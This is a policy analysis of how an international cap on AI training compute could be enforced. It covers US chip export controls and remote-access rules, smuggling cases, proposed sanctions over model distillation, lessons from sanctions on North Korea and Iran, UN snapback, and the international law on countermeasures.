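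The newest controls cover remote access, in which a customer rents computing power without owning a chip. The November 2026 rule applies when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold a key issue and says companies should consider commenting on it. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which could cross MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in two to six weeks, by the estimates used earlier for training times. A Chinese company could therefore train a model that the draft treaty would ban without renting enough compute to need a license.

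A customer could also spread its work over several unconnected providers. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be about ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to examine the accounts of many more universities and ordinary businesses. The November rule covers data centers abroad, while the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would make clear that American export law also covers foreigners who rent chips located in the United States.

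### Tightening the controls against one suspect

Officials could tighten each of these controls against a single company or country.

| Control | How officials could tighten it | When the suspect would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Require a license for weaker chips going to the suspect's country | At the next shipment |
| Licenses | Presume refusal and revoke existing licenses | At the next shipment |
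| Entity List | Add the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers | At once from honest sellers, later from smugglers |
| Foreign direct product rule | Cover everything the suspect orders from foreign factories | Within months |
| End-use checks | Make further sales depend on an immediate site visit | Within days, if the host agrees |
| Chipmaking machines | Stop new machines, then spare parts and repairs | Over months or years |
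| Remote access | Require cloud companies to close the suspect's accounts | Within hours or days |

Closing accounts takes away compute the suspect is already using, while the other measures leave its existing chips running. Large cloud companies generally expect AI servers to last five or six years. If a tenth of a suspect's chips failed each year, 73 percent would still work after three years of a perfect embargo. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the surviving chips could do 2.7 times as much after one year as the whole stock could at the start.

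An embargo makes a country fall behind rivals that keep buying chips, but it doesn't stop the country from building more capable models than it has now. This makes an embargo much more useful in a race than for enforcing a limit that applies to everyone. It can still delay a violator that hasn't finished stockpiling. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take four to ten months on 100,000 H100s. If the embargo stopped the violator at 50,000, the run would take eight to 19 months, which might give inspectors and negotiators enough time to act.

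### American policy since 2022

The Biden administration introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and expanded them in October 2023 and December 2024 to keep China behind. It proposed no limit on American training runs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half was to increase computing power in the United States and allied countries.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the closest any government had come to licensing AI compute worldwide. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to keep the compute for the largest training runs in the United States and trusted partner countries. Industry and several allies objected,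 and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher). In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) reports that Trump had initially asked for 20 percent. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, an estimated six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 percent.

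Few of these chips arrived at first. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing caused part of the delay by reviewing imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

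Sales then rose before stopping. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 a chip, those sales would amount to around 80,000 chips, so Bessent's remark about scarce Chinese orders may describe the most recent weeks better than the whole autumn.

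By early December 2026, BIS could still license H200 sales to China, but Nvidia had no plans to ship the chip there. The United States still barred China from buying better American chips. Foreign data centers that already served Chinese companies above the new threshold had until about February 17 to get a license. Sellers also needed licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned companies that met reporting requirements.

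The November rule also contains something like an enforcement ladder for governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new chip license requirements, lower standing under American export rules, or blacklisting of the people and companies involved. Unlike the MIRI draft, the rule doesn't let the accused government answer before a council.

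### What happens when a government sells its controls

The United States has repeatedly relaxed chip controls in return for money or trade concessions, so a target state has less reason to expect that it will suffer for a violation. Suppose a state thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the United States would impose an embargo, but a 50 percent chance that it could soon bargain its way out. The chance of a lasting embargo is then only 45 percent, so the embargo would have to hurt twice as much to deter the state as one it could not bargain away.

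The payments also give the US government a financial reason not to stop the sales. A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion comes to $600 million a quarter, which the Treasury would lose under an embargo, in addition to the revenue American companies would lose. *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (Chatham House, 2025) criticizes the 15 percent charge for confusing security aims with trade aims and doing nothing to ease the security concern.

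Some relief from controls has to be on offer, because a state gains nothing by complying if the controls will stay in place anyway. In proposing a replacement for the diffusion rule in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using access to chips as leverage. But relief strengthens a compute regime only if the target has to comply with the regime to get it. In the 2025 truce, the United States suspended a rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, and China paused controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Neither side had to limit its AI development. The H200 decision came about six weeks later, and a December analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

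China may have learned from this that threatening to withhold raw materials wins relief better than obeying American rules does. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, predicted in August 2025 that Trump's emphasis on trade would encourage Beijing to ask for looser controls. The strict rule of November 2026 may repair some of the damage, since Washington issued it days before a summit where it might have traded the rule away. But Chinese officials could also see the rule as something to bargain over at the next summit.

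### Smuggling, prosecutions and staff

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The true number is very uncertain, but 140,000 chips would be enough for 14 clusters of 10,000, each of which could cross the MIRI draft's limit in about one to three days.

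American prosecutors have brought larger cases as the trade has grown:

- In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and trying to export newer ones.
- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.
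- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme.

The biggest recent fines were against companies in other parts of the supply chain. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC.

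For large shipments, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the goods. If a smuggler's profit is 50 percent of that value, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of getting caught is above 25 percent. Criminal violations also carry up to 20 years in prison, which should deter an American executive more than a fine does but will matter less to an organizer who never leaves China.

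BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle all controlled exports, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and one officer stationed abroad covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress then raised the agency's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million. Under the November rule, staff must also review chip exports to five more countries and judge which data centers serve Chinese customers. BIS also processes the licenses, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

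The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

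Accounts differ on why Commerce delayed listing Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months even though Bessent wanted it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case while it conducted a criminal investigation. Both accounts could be true. During those 17 months, a company with 1,000 H100s could have crossed the 10^24 limit more than a dozen times. To stop a training run, officials would have to cut off a suspect's chip supply before building the criminal case.

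### The threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal, in which countries agree to slow their own development of advanced AI, if it keeps China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling if it wants a deal that binds both countries. Throttling means slowing a rival's AI development from outside, most obviously by restricting chips and rented compute.

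This is a compellent threat because it is meant to make China agree to something new. It makes having no deal less attractive to China, but how much less depends on China's own chip industry, as Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show. The table gives the computing power in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use. Strict enforcement in the table means stopping smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrawing the H200 licenses. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud companies.

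| China's chip production by 2030 | Strict enforcement | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

Suppose a pacing deal would hold the American lead at sixfold. If Chinese leaders expect their chip production to grow slowly, the deal is much better for them than strict enforcement, which would leave a 17-fold gap. If they expect it to grow quickly, they would do better to refuse, because even strict enforcement would leave only a fivefold gap. They have publicly committed themselves to a strong domestic chip industry, so they may well expect fast growth even if that forecast is wrong. In that case, the threat of strict enforcement would not persuade them to accept a deal, though they might still want one because they fear losing control of AI.

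The United States has kept the best chips off limits to China since 2022, and the November rule also restricts rented compute. Washington can still threaten to enforce its existing rules more strictly, but offering to relax them may now influence China more than any further threat. Relief would have to reduce the American lead, because China would otherwise remain in second place, but many Americans who support the controls want to preserve that lead.

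China would need to believe the offer too. The United States imposed the controls to stay ahead and has never offered to lift them in exchange for mutual limits. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both American calls for a slowdown and American opposition to one as ways of containing China. State media have an interest in presenting the debate this way, but the suspicion is understandable, because some American supporters of pacing argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and they want tighter chip controls to make sure it does. A Chinese negotiator could see that as a plan to slow China whether or not it signs.

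Finally, throttling may act too slowly. A threat to reduce China's share of the world's compute by 2030 has little force if either country expects AI to automate AI research before then. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends a gentler start, with the two governments defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The approaches are compatible, and the gentler one could build some of the trust that a threat would not. Throttling might help start negotiations while China still needs foreign compute, but it would do little to keep China in a deal after that need ended.

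### Retaliation and self-reliance

China can cut off supplies as well. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sides at each layer of the AI industry and rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and China dominant in critical raw materials. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some foreign carmakers ran short and stopped production within weeks. That October, China announced that it would also control foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths, a measure that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It paused this expansion in the truce a few weeks later.

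An embargo on magnets does harm faster than an embargo on chips, which favors China. A factory without magnets may have to close within weeks, while a data center without new chips can run for years. If the two sides embargoed each other, the state enforcing a compute limit could suffer serious harm long before the violator did. Stockpiles and new mines would reduce that risk, but mines and refineries take years to build. Rhodium Group expects that Washington will probably neither fully enforce its controls nor give them up, partly because it fears retaliation.

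Beijing is also preparing to control exports of AI itself. In October 2026, it published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, so American companies could keep using Chinese open-weight models already released, but it would let Beijing withhold future technology. It could also help China enforce an international agreement, if one were ever reached, because it would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models abroad.

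A slower risk is that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls bought time but also encouraged Chinese companies to develop substitutes and more efficient methods. The Carnegie Endowment's December analysis points out that China's effort to build its own supply chain long predates the American controls, so they can't have caused all of it. They may still have made it more urgent.

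China remains well behind in chips. A Hudson Institute analysis finds that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and estimates that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still trails Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Loosening the controls hasn't made China give up its own chip industry. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing made some imports conditional on companies also buying domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They also cite an estimate that the January policy would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips it is expected to produce in 2026.

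On this evidence, the controls have so far done more to hold China back than to help it catch up. But they work as a threat only while China needs foreign chips. Tang and Tran warn that every new condition on sales can shorten that period, because it gives Chinese companies another reason to buy at home. A government that expects to need an embargo later to stop a serious violation might therefore want to use export controls sparingly now.

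### The WTO's security exception

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export bans between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Article I requires each member to treat all others alike. A chip embargo by one member against another would breach both articles unless an exception applied.

Governments invoke the exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods that supply a military, or is taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each member alone decides whether the exception applies.

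WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, the panel ruled that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and accepted Russia's defense, requiring only that the restrictions could plausibly protect the interests Russia had named. In a 2020 dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, the panel accepted the security defense for some Saudi measures but not for the failure to prosecute a television pirate, which it found had no plausible connection to Saudi security. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum and American labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong. They found that the tensions behind these measures were not serious enough to count as an emergency.

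China began a case against the American chip controls that same month. The United States could argue that AI chips supply China's military, which may be easier to defend than a claim of emergency. Selling the H200 for a 25 percent charge weakens that argument, since a government doesn't usually sell a rival something it considers a danger to its essential security.

A defeat at the WTO would do the United States little harm. It has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing. The allies that the United States needs are more exposed because the European Union and Japan have joined an alternative appeals system, as has China. Beijing could therefore obtain a binding ruling against Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking machines. China's own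 export controls are subject to the same law. In 2014, the WTO ruled against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended as conservation, and China abolished them the following year.

The members of a compute treaty could agree not to challenge one another's embargoes, but the agreement wouldn't bind a country outside the treaty. Another part of Article XXI protects action that a country takes under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security, so an embargo ordered by the UN Security Council would be much safer legally than one imposed by a few chip-producing countries on their own.

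## Sanctions, asset freezes and the Security Council

Export controls affect only a violator that still needs foreign chips or rented computing power. Sanctions restrict money, trade or travel, so they can also hurt a violator that already has all the chips it wants. A government can impose them on a country, a company, a single engineer, or a foreign bank that does business with any of these.

### What each measure does

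| Measure | Effect | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | The target still owns its property in the sanctioning country but can't use or sell it, and nobody there may do business with the target | Companies and people with money or customers abroad |
| Investment ban | Investors may not buy the target's shares or debt | Companies that depend on foreign capital |
| Visa ban | Named people may not enter the country | Executives, officials and researchers |
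| Secondary sanctions | Foreign firms that deal with the target risk sanctions themselves | Banks, shippers and cloud companies in third countries |
| UN sanctions | Every UN member must apply the measures that the Security Council orders | A whole country, or people and firms that the Council names |

American asset freezes reach beyond American territory because most international payments in dollars pass through American banks. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, an AI start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. The department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a program that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

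The restrictions on two of MiraclePlus's investment funds combine several measures in the table. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, freezes the funds' property and bans all transactions with them except imports of goods. American banks may not lend either fund more than $10 million in any 12 months. The notice also bars the funds' payments and currency trades from the American financial system and Americans from buying significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt. A fund that raises Chinese money for Chinese start-ups may not lose much, but other investors have learned that backing a company like Zhisuan can get them sanctioned too.

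A coalition enforcing a compute limit could add penalties specific to AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests banning imports of AI services from countries that stay outside its proposed treaty and offering members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters. Scher and colleagues mention that members could stop outsiders from renting their chips or using their AI models over the internet. These penalties would work faster than an investment ban, but a country with good models of its own could ignore most of them.

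### A proposal for sanctions over distillation

The most detailed plan for graduated sanctions on AI companies deals with distillation, in which a developer prompts one AI model and uses its answers to train another. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers often do this legitimately with their own models. When they do it to a competitor's model without permission, they gain some of its abilities without paying for the compute that went into it. Distillation would therefore weaken a compute limit as well as export controls.

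In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The next month, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposed that the United States respond in three phases.

| Phase | Measures | Legal authority | Trigger |
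|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the three companies on the Entity List, with export licenses refused by default | Export control regulations | Specific facts that give "reasonable cause to believe" a company threatens American security |
| 2 | Forbid American cloud companies to sell them computing power for training; freeze the assets of the individuals and account brokers involved; restrict investment and military purchasing | A new executive order under the emergency-powers law; two existing lists of companies tied to China's military | Enough evidence for each target |
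| 3 | Freeze the companies' own assets and those of subsidiaries they at least half own; sanction foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that help them | The same executive order | The companies keep distilling |

The plan starts with the Entity List because its standard of proof is low and the public evidence probably meets it. The second phase closes a gap in the first, since a company on the list could still rent compute. It also punishes the people who ran the campaigns before it punishes whole companies. The third phase includes secondary sanctions, which would force a data center in Southeast Asia to choose between its Chinese customer and access to the American financial system. Just Security warns that starting with this phase would risk retaliation and give up the leverage of holding a harsher penalty in reserve.

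The companies could stop the process by making verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts, but the plan doesn't explain how anyone would verify compliance. The brokers mixed distillation with ordinary requests and replaced banned accounts within hours, so American companies might not know whether distillation had stopped or become harder to detect. Breaches of a compute limit would be somewhat easier to detect, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. The plan also sets no deadline for moving from one phase to the next.

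Just Security rejects two other legal routes as first steps. American prosecutors could charge people in China but would rarely be able to arrest them. The law used against Zhisuan punishes trade secret theft, and a model's answers to its users may not be trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks a trade secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, nevertheless recommends considering the law used against Zhisuan alongside the Entity List.

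The US government prepared penalties during the rest of 2026 but did not impose them. In April, a House committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill that would publish a list of distillers and authorize asset freezes. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* approves of the bill's wording that the president "may" impose sanctions, because the option to hold back gives the president something to bargain with. In June, Stan reported that a government panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). In August, senators introduced a bill similar to the House's (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty,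 *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) noted that no company had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. After eight months of threats without even the first phase taking effect, Chinese companies had probably learned that they could discount the third.

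The technical defenses that Just Security considered insufficient seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Z.AI's model could still be only a few months late. But they suggest that denying a company distillation or computing power can slow it down even before any asset freeze.

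### How often sanctions work

The best-known evidence on how often sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 cases between 1914 and 2000. They rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had met the demands and on how much the sanctions had contributed, then multiplied the two ratings. They counted a score of 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession to which sanctions contributed substantially would qualify. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of cases. The rate was 51 percent when the sanctioning government wanted a modest policy change, but around 30 percent for most larger goals. Giving up a national AI project would be a very large concession for a great power.

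Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that even these figures were far too high. He reexamined an earlier edition of the data, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them, a success rate of about 4 percent. He concluded that force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others, the target had not conceded in eight, six were not really cases of economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict because governments rarely use sanctions alone. Elliott's approach seems more useful for an enforcement ladder, which is supposed to combine economic pressure with the possibility of force. Pape's count is still a reason not to rely on sanctions when nobody is willing to escalate.

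Both counts mostly leave out threats that worked. If a government gives in when another threatens sanctions, nobody imposes them and the case may never enter the data. Suppose 100 governments consider violating a compute limit. Sixty depend heavily on foreign trade and back down when threatened with sanctions. The remaining 40 go ahead, and sanctions stop eight of them. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 percent, even though threats and sanctions together had stopped 68 of the 100.

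Daniel Drezner found evidence of this effect in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Many American disputes ended at the threat stage, and the targets in those cases made larger concessions than targets that waited for sanctions. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi later assembled a dataset of 1,412 cases of threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Many of these were trade disputes, in which a government gives up much less by conceding than it would by abandoning a weapon or a leading AI program.

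Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is closer to the AI problem. Miller found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programs after American law began, in the late 1970s, to require aid cutoffs for countries that pursued certain nuclear technologies. The countries that started programs anyway mostly had few American ties to lose, which helps explain why sanctions on them usually failed. By the same reasoning, a threat of sanctions could keep many importing countries from starting an illegal AI project, but it would have much less effect on China or on a state as isolated as North Korea.

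### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The early measures mainly covered arms, nuclear and missile technology, luxury goods, and the assets and travel of people in the weapons programs. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. The Council didn't aim at the wider economy until 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year.

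These later sanctions badly damaged North Korea's economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 percent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at the country's main nuclear site if the Council lifted most of the sanctions from those two years. The United States wanted him to give up more, and the talks collapsed. The pressure had therefore brought North Korea to bargain, but only after it had the bomb and missiles that might reach the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads by early 2025.

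Enforcement depended on China, which accounted for more than 90 percent of North Korea's trade and didn't want its neighbor to collapse. North Korea also found new income. UN experts investigated cyberattacks that they suspected had earned it about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, mostly in cryptocurrency. In March 2024, Russia, which was by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions stayed in force because ending them would have required another vote.

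In this case, the timing of the sanctions mattered more than their breadth. The Council imposed its strongest economic measures 11 years after the first test, too late to prevent the outcome it feared. An AI violator could take only weeks to reach the point where such measures come too late.

### Iran

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 for refusing to stop enriching uranium. The strongest pressure came from outside the UN. From 2012, the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled Iranian oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. That year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and his government reached an interim nuclear agreement in November.

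In the full agreement of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection. It gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that its breakout time, here the time needed to produce material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. Sanctions helped secure the agreement, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. Without that concession, the same pressure might well have produced no agreement.

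Almost seven years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the interim agreement, and in that time Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. Even an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could cross the MIRI draft's limit in less than seven years.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. A violator offered relief from AI sanctions would have reason to distrust the offer, because it would be giving up chips or a half-trained model in return for a promise that the next American president could break.

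### How snapback works

The Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The countries that negotiated with Iran expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement, therefore reversed the question the Council would vote on.

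Under the snapback procedure, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the old sanctions lifted, or they returned automatically. Any Western permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

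Britain, France and Germany gave notice to restore UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025, two months after the air strikes on its nuclear sites. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and six earlier Security Council resolutions came back into force on September 27, New York time. These imposed an arms embargo and asset freezes and demanded that Iran stop enrichment.

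Russia and China called the move legally void and said they would not treat the sanctions as restored. The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, after leaving the agreement, but 13 of the other 14 Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Snapback can restore a legal obligation despite a veto, but it can't make a great power enforce it, and China was the main buyer of Iran's oil.

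### Whether a compute agreement could copy it

Snapback can only restore sanctions that already exist. The Council had passed its sanctions on Iran years before and only had to bring them back. No UN sanctions cover AI compute, so the Council would have to adopt a package when the agreement began and suspend it immediately.

All five permanent members would have to let that resolution pass. They readily accepted the Iranian procedure because it could never be used against them. Under a compute agreement, the most important potential violators would be the United States and China, and each would be giving the other the power to trigger sanctions against it. They would be much more likely to accept a snapback that applied only to other countries. Such a snapback would still be useful against a smaller state allied with a permanent member.

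The same principle could work inside a treaty without the UN. The World Trade Organization adopts its panels' rulings unless every member agrees to reject them, a rule meant to stop the losing country from blocking a ruling. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets the United States or China block a finding against itself. A treaty could instead make permission to run a large cluster expire every month unless both countries renew it, so that neither could use a veto to protect its own violation.

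This would allow abuse in the other direction, because China could close every large American data center by refusing to renew the permission. Possible safeguards include requiring a finding from independent technical inspectors first, or suspending the accuser's clusters as well until an inspection is complete, to deter false accusations. The second is harsh on an honest accuser, but accepting the suspension could show that the accuser took the matter seriously.

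A compute snapback would have to be faster too. The Iranian procedure allowed 30 days after a complaint, and the dispute-settlement stage before that could take about five weeks. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could cross the limit in less than 30 days. The agreement would need to suspend operations at the suspected site when a complaint is filed and leave sanctions for later.

### What international law allows

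Most mild sanctions are what lawyers call retorsion, an act that is unfriendly but lawful and so needs no legal justification. A state can usually refuse visas, end voluntary aid or decline to sell chips, unless it has promised otherwise in a trade or investment treaty. It can do this to members of an AI compute treaty or to outsiders, with or without proof of a violation.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but is lawful as a response to another state's wrong. For example, a government might suspend an aviation treaty or freeze a foreign central bank's reserves, which are normally immune. The rules are in Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the Articles as existing law, although they aren't a treaty.

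Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrong, and only to make it comply, not to punish it. They should be reversible as far as possible, so a government can freeze money or hold chips but will find it much harder to justify confiscating or destroying them. Article 50 rules out the use or threat of force and any violation of fundamental human rights. Article 51 requires the response to be proportionate to the injury. Under Article 52, the enforcing state must ask the violator to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps first to protect its rights. Article 53 requires it to stop once the violator complies.

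A government that takes countermeasures against an innocent state commits a wrong itself, even if the mistake was honest. In the earlier example of two independent alarms, 13 percent of the targets were innocent. An enforcer with evidence of that quality would be safer using retorsion.

Countermeasures also require a wrong committed by a state, and a private company's training run doesn't automatically count as its government's act. The distillation campaigns would therefore justify countermeasures against China only if Beijing had directed them or failed in a duty to stop them. A treaty can create that duty. MIRI's draft treaty requires each member to prevent prohibited activity by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a government that ignored an illegal cluster would itself be in breach.

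Lawyers disagree about whether states that haven't suffered directly may take countermeasures. Article 54 leaves the question open by design. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and others froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, though Russia had not attacked them. Supporters see the freeze as evidence that the law now allows such countermeasures, but many other countries have not accepted that view.

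A compute treaty might avoid the dispute. Article 42 treats every member as injured if a breach "radically changes the position" of all of them, and the Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each member disarms on condition that the others do. A cap on AI training would work similarly. If one member secretly trained a far larger model, the others could argue that they were all injured and could all respond.

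Members could also suspend the treaty toward the violator. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. But suspending the cap for themselves would start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, so it would make more sense to suspend the violator's benefits, such as chip deliveries or the use of shared clusters. Finke also points to Article 62, which lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks a member might invoke it if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

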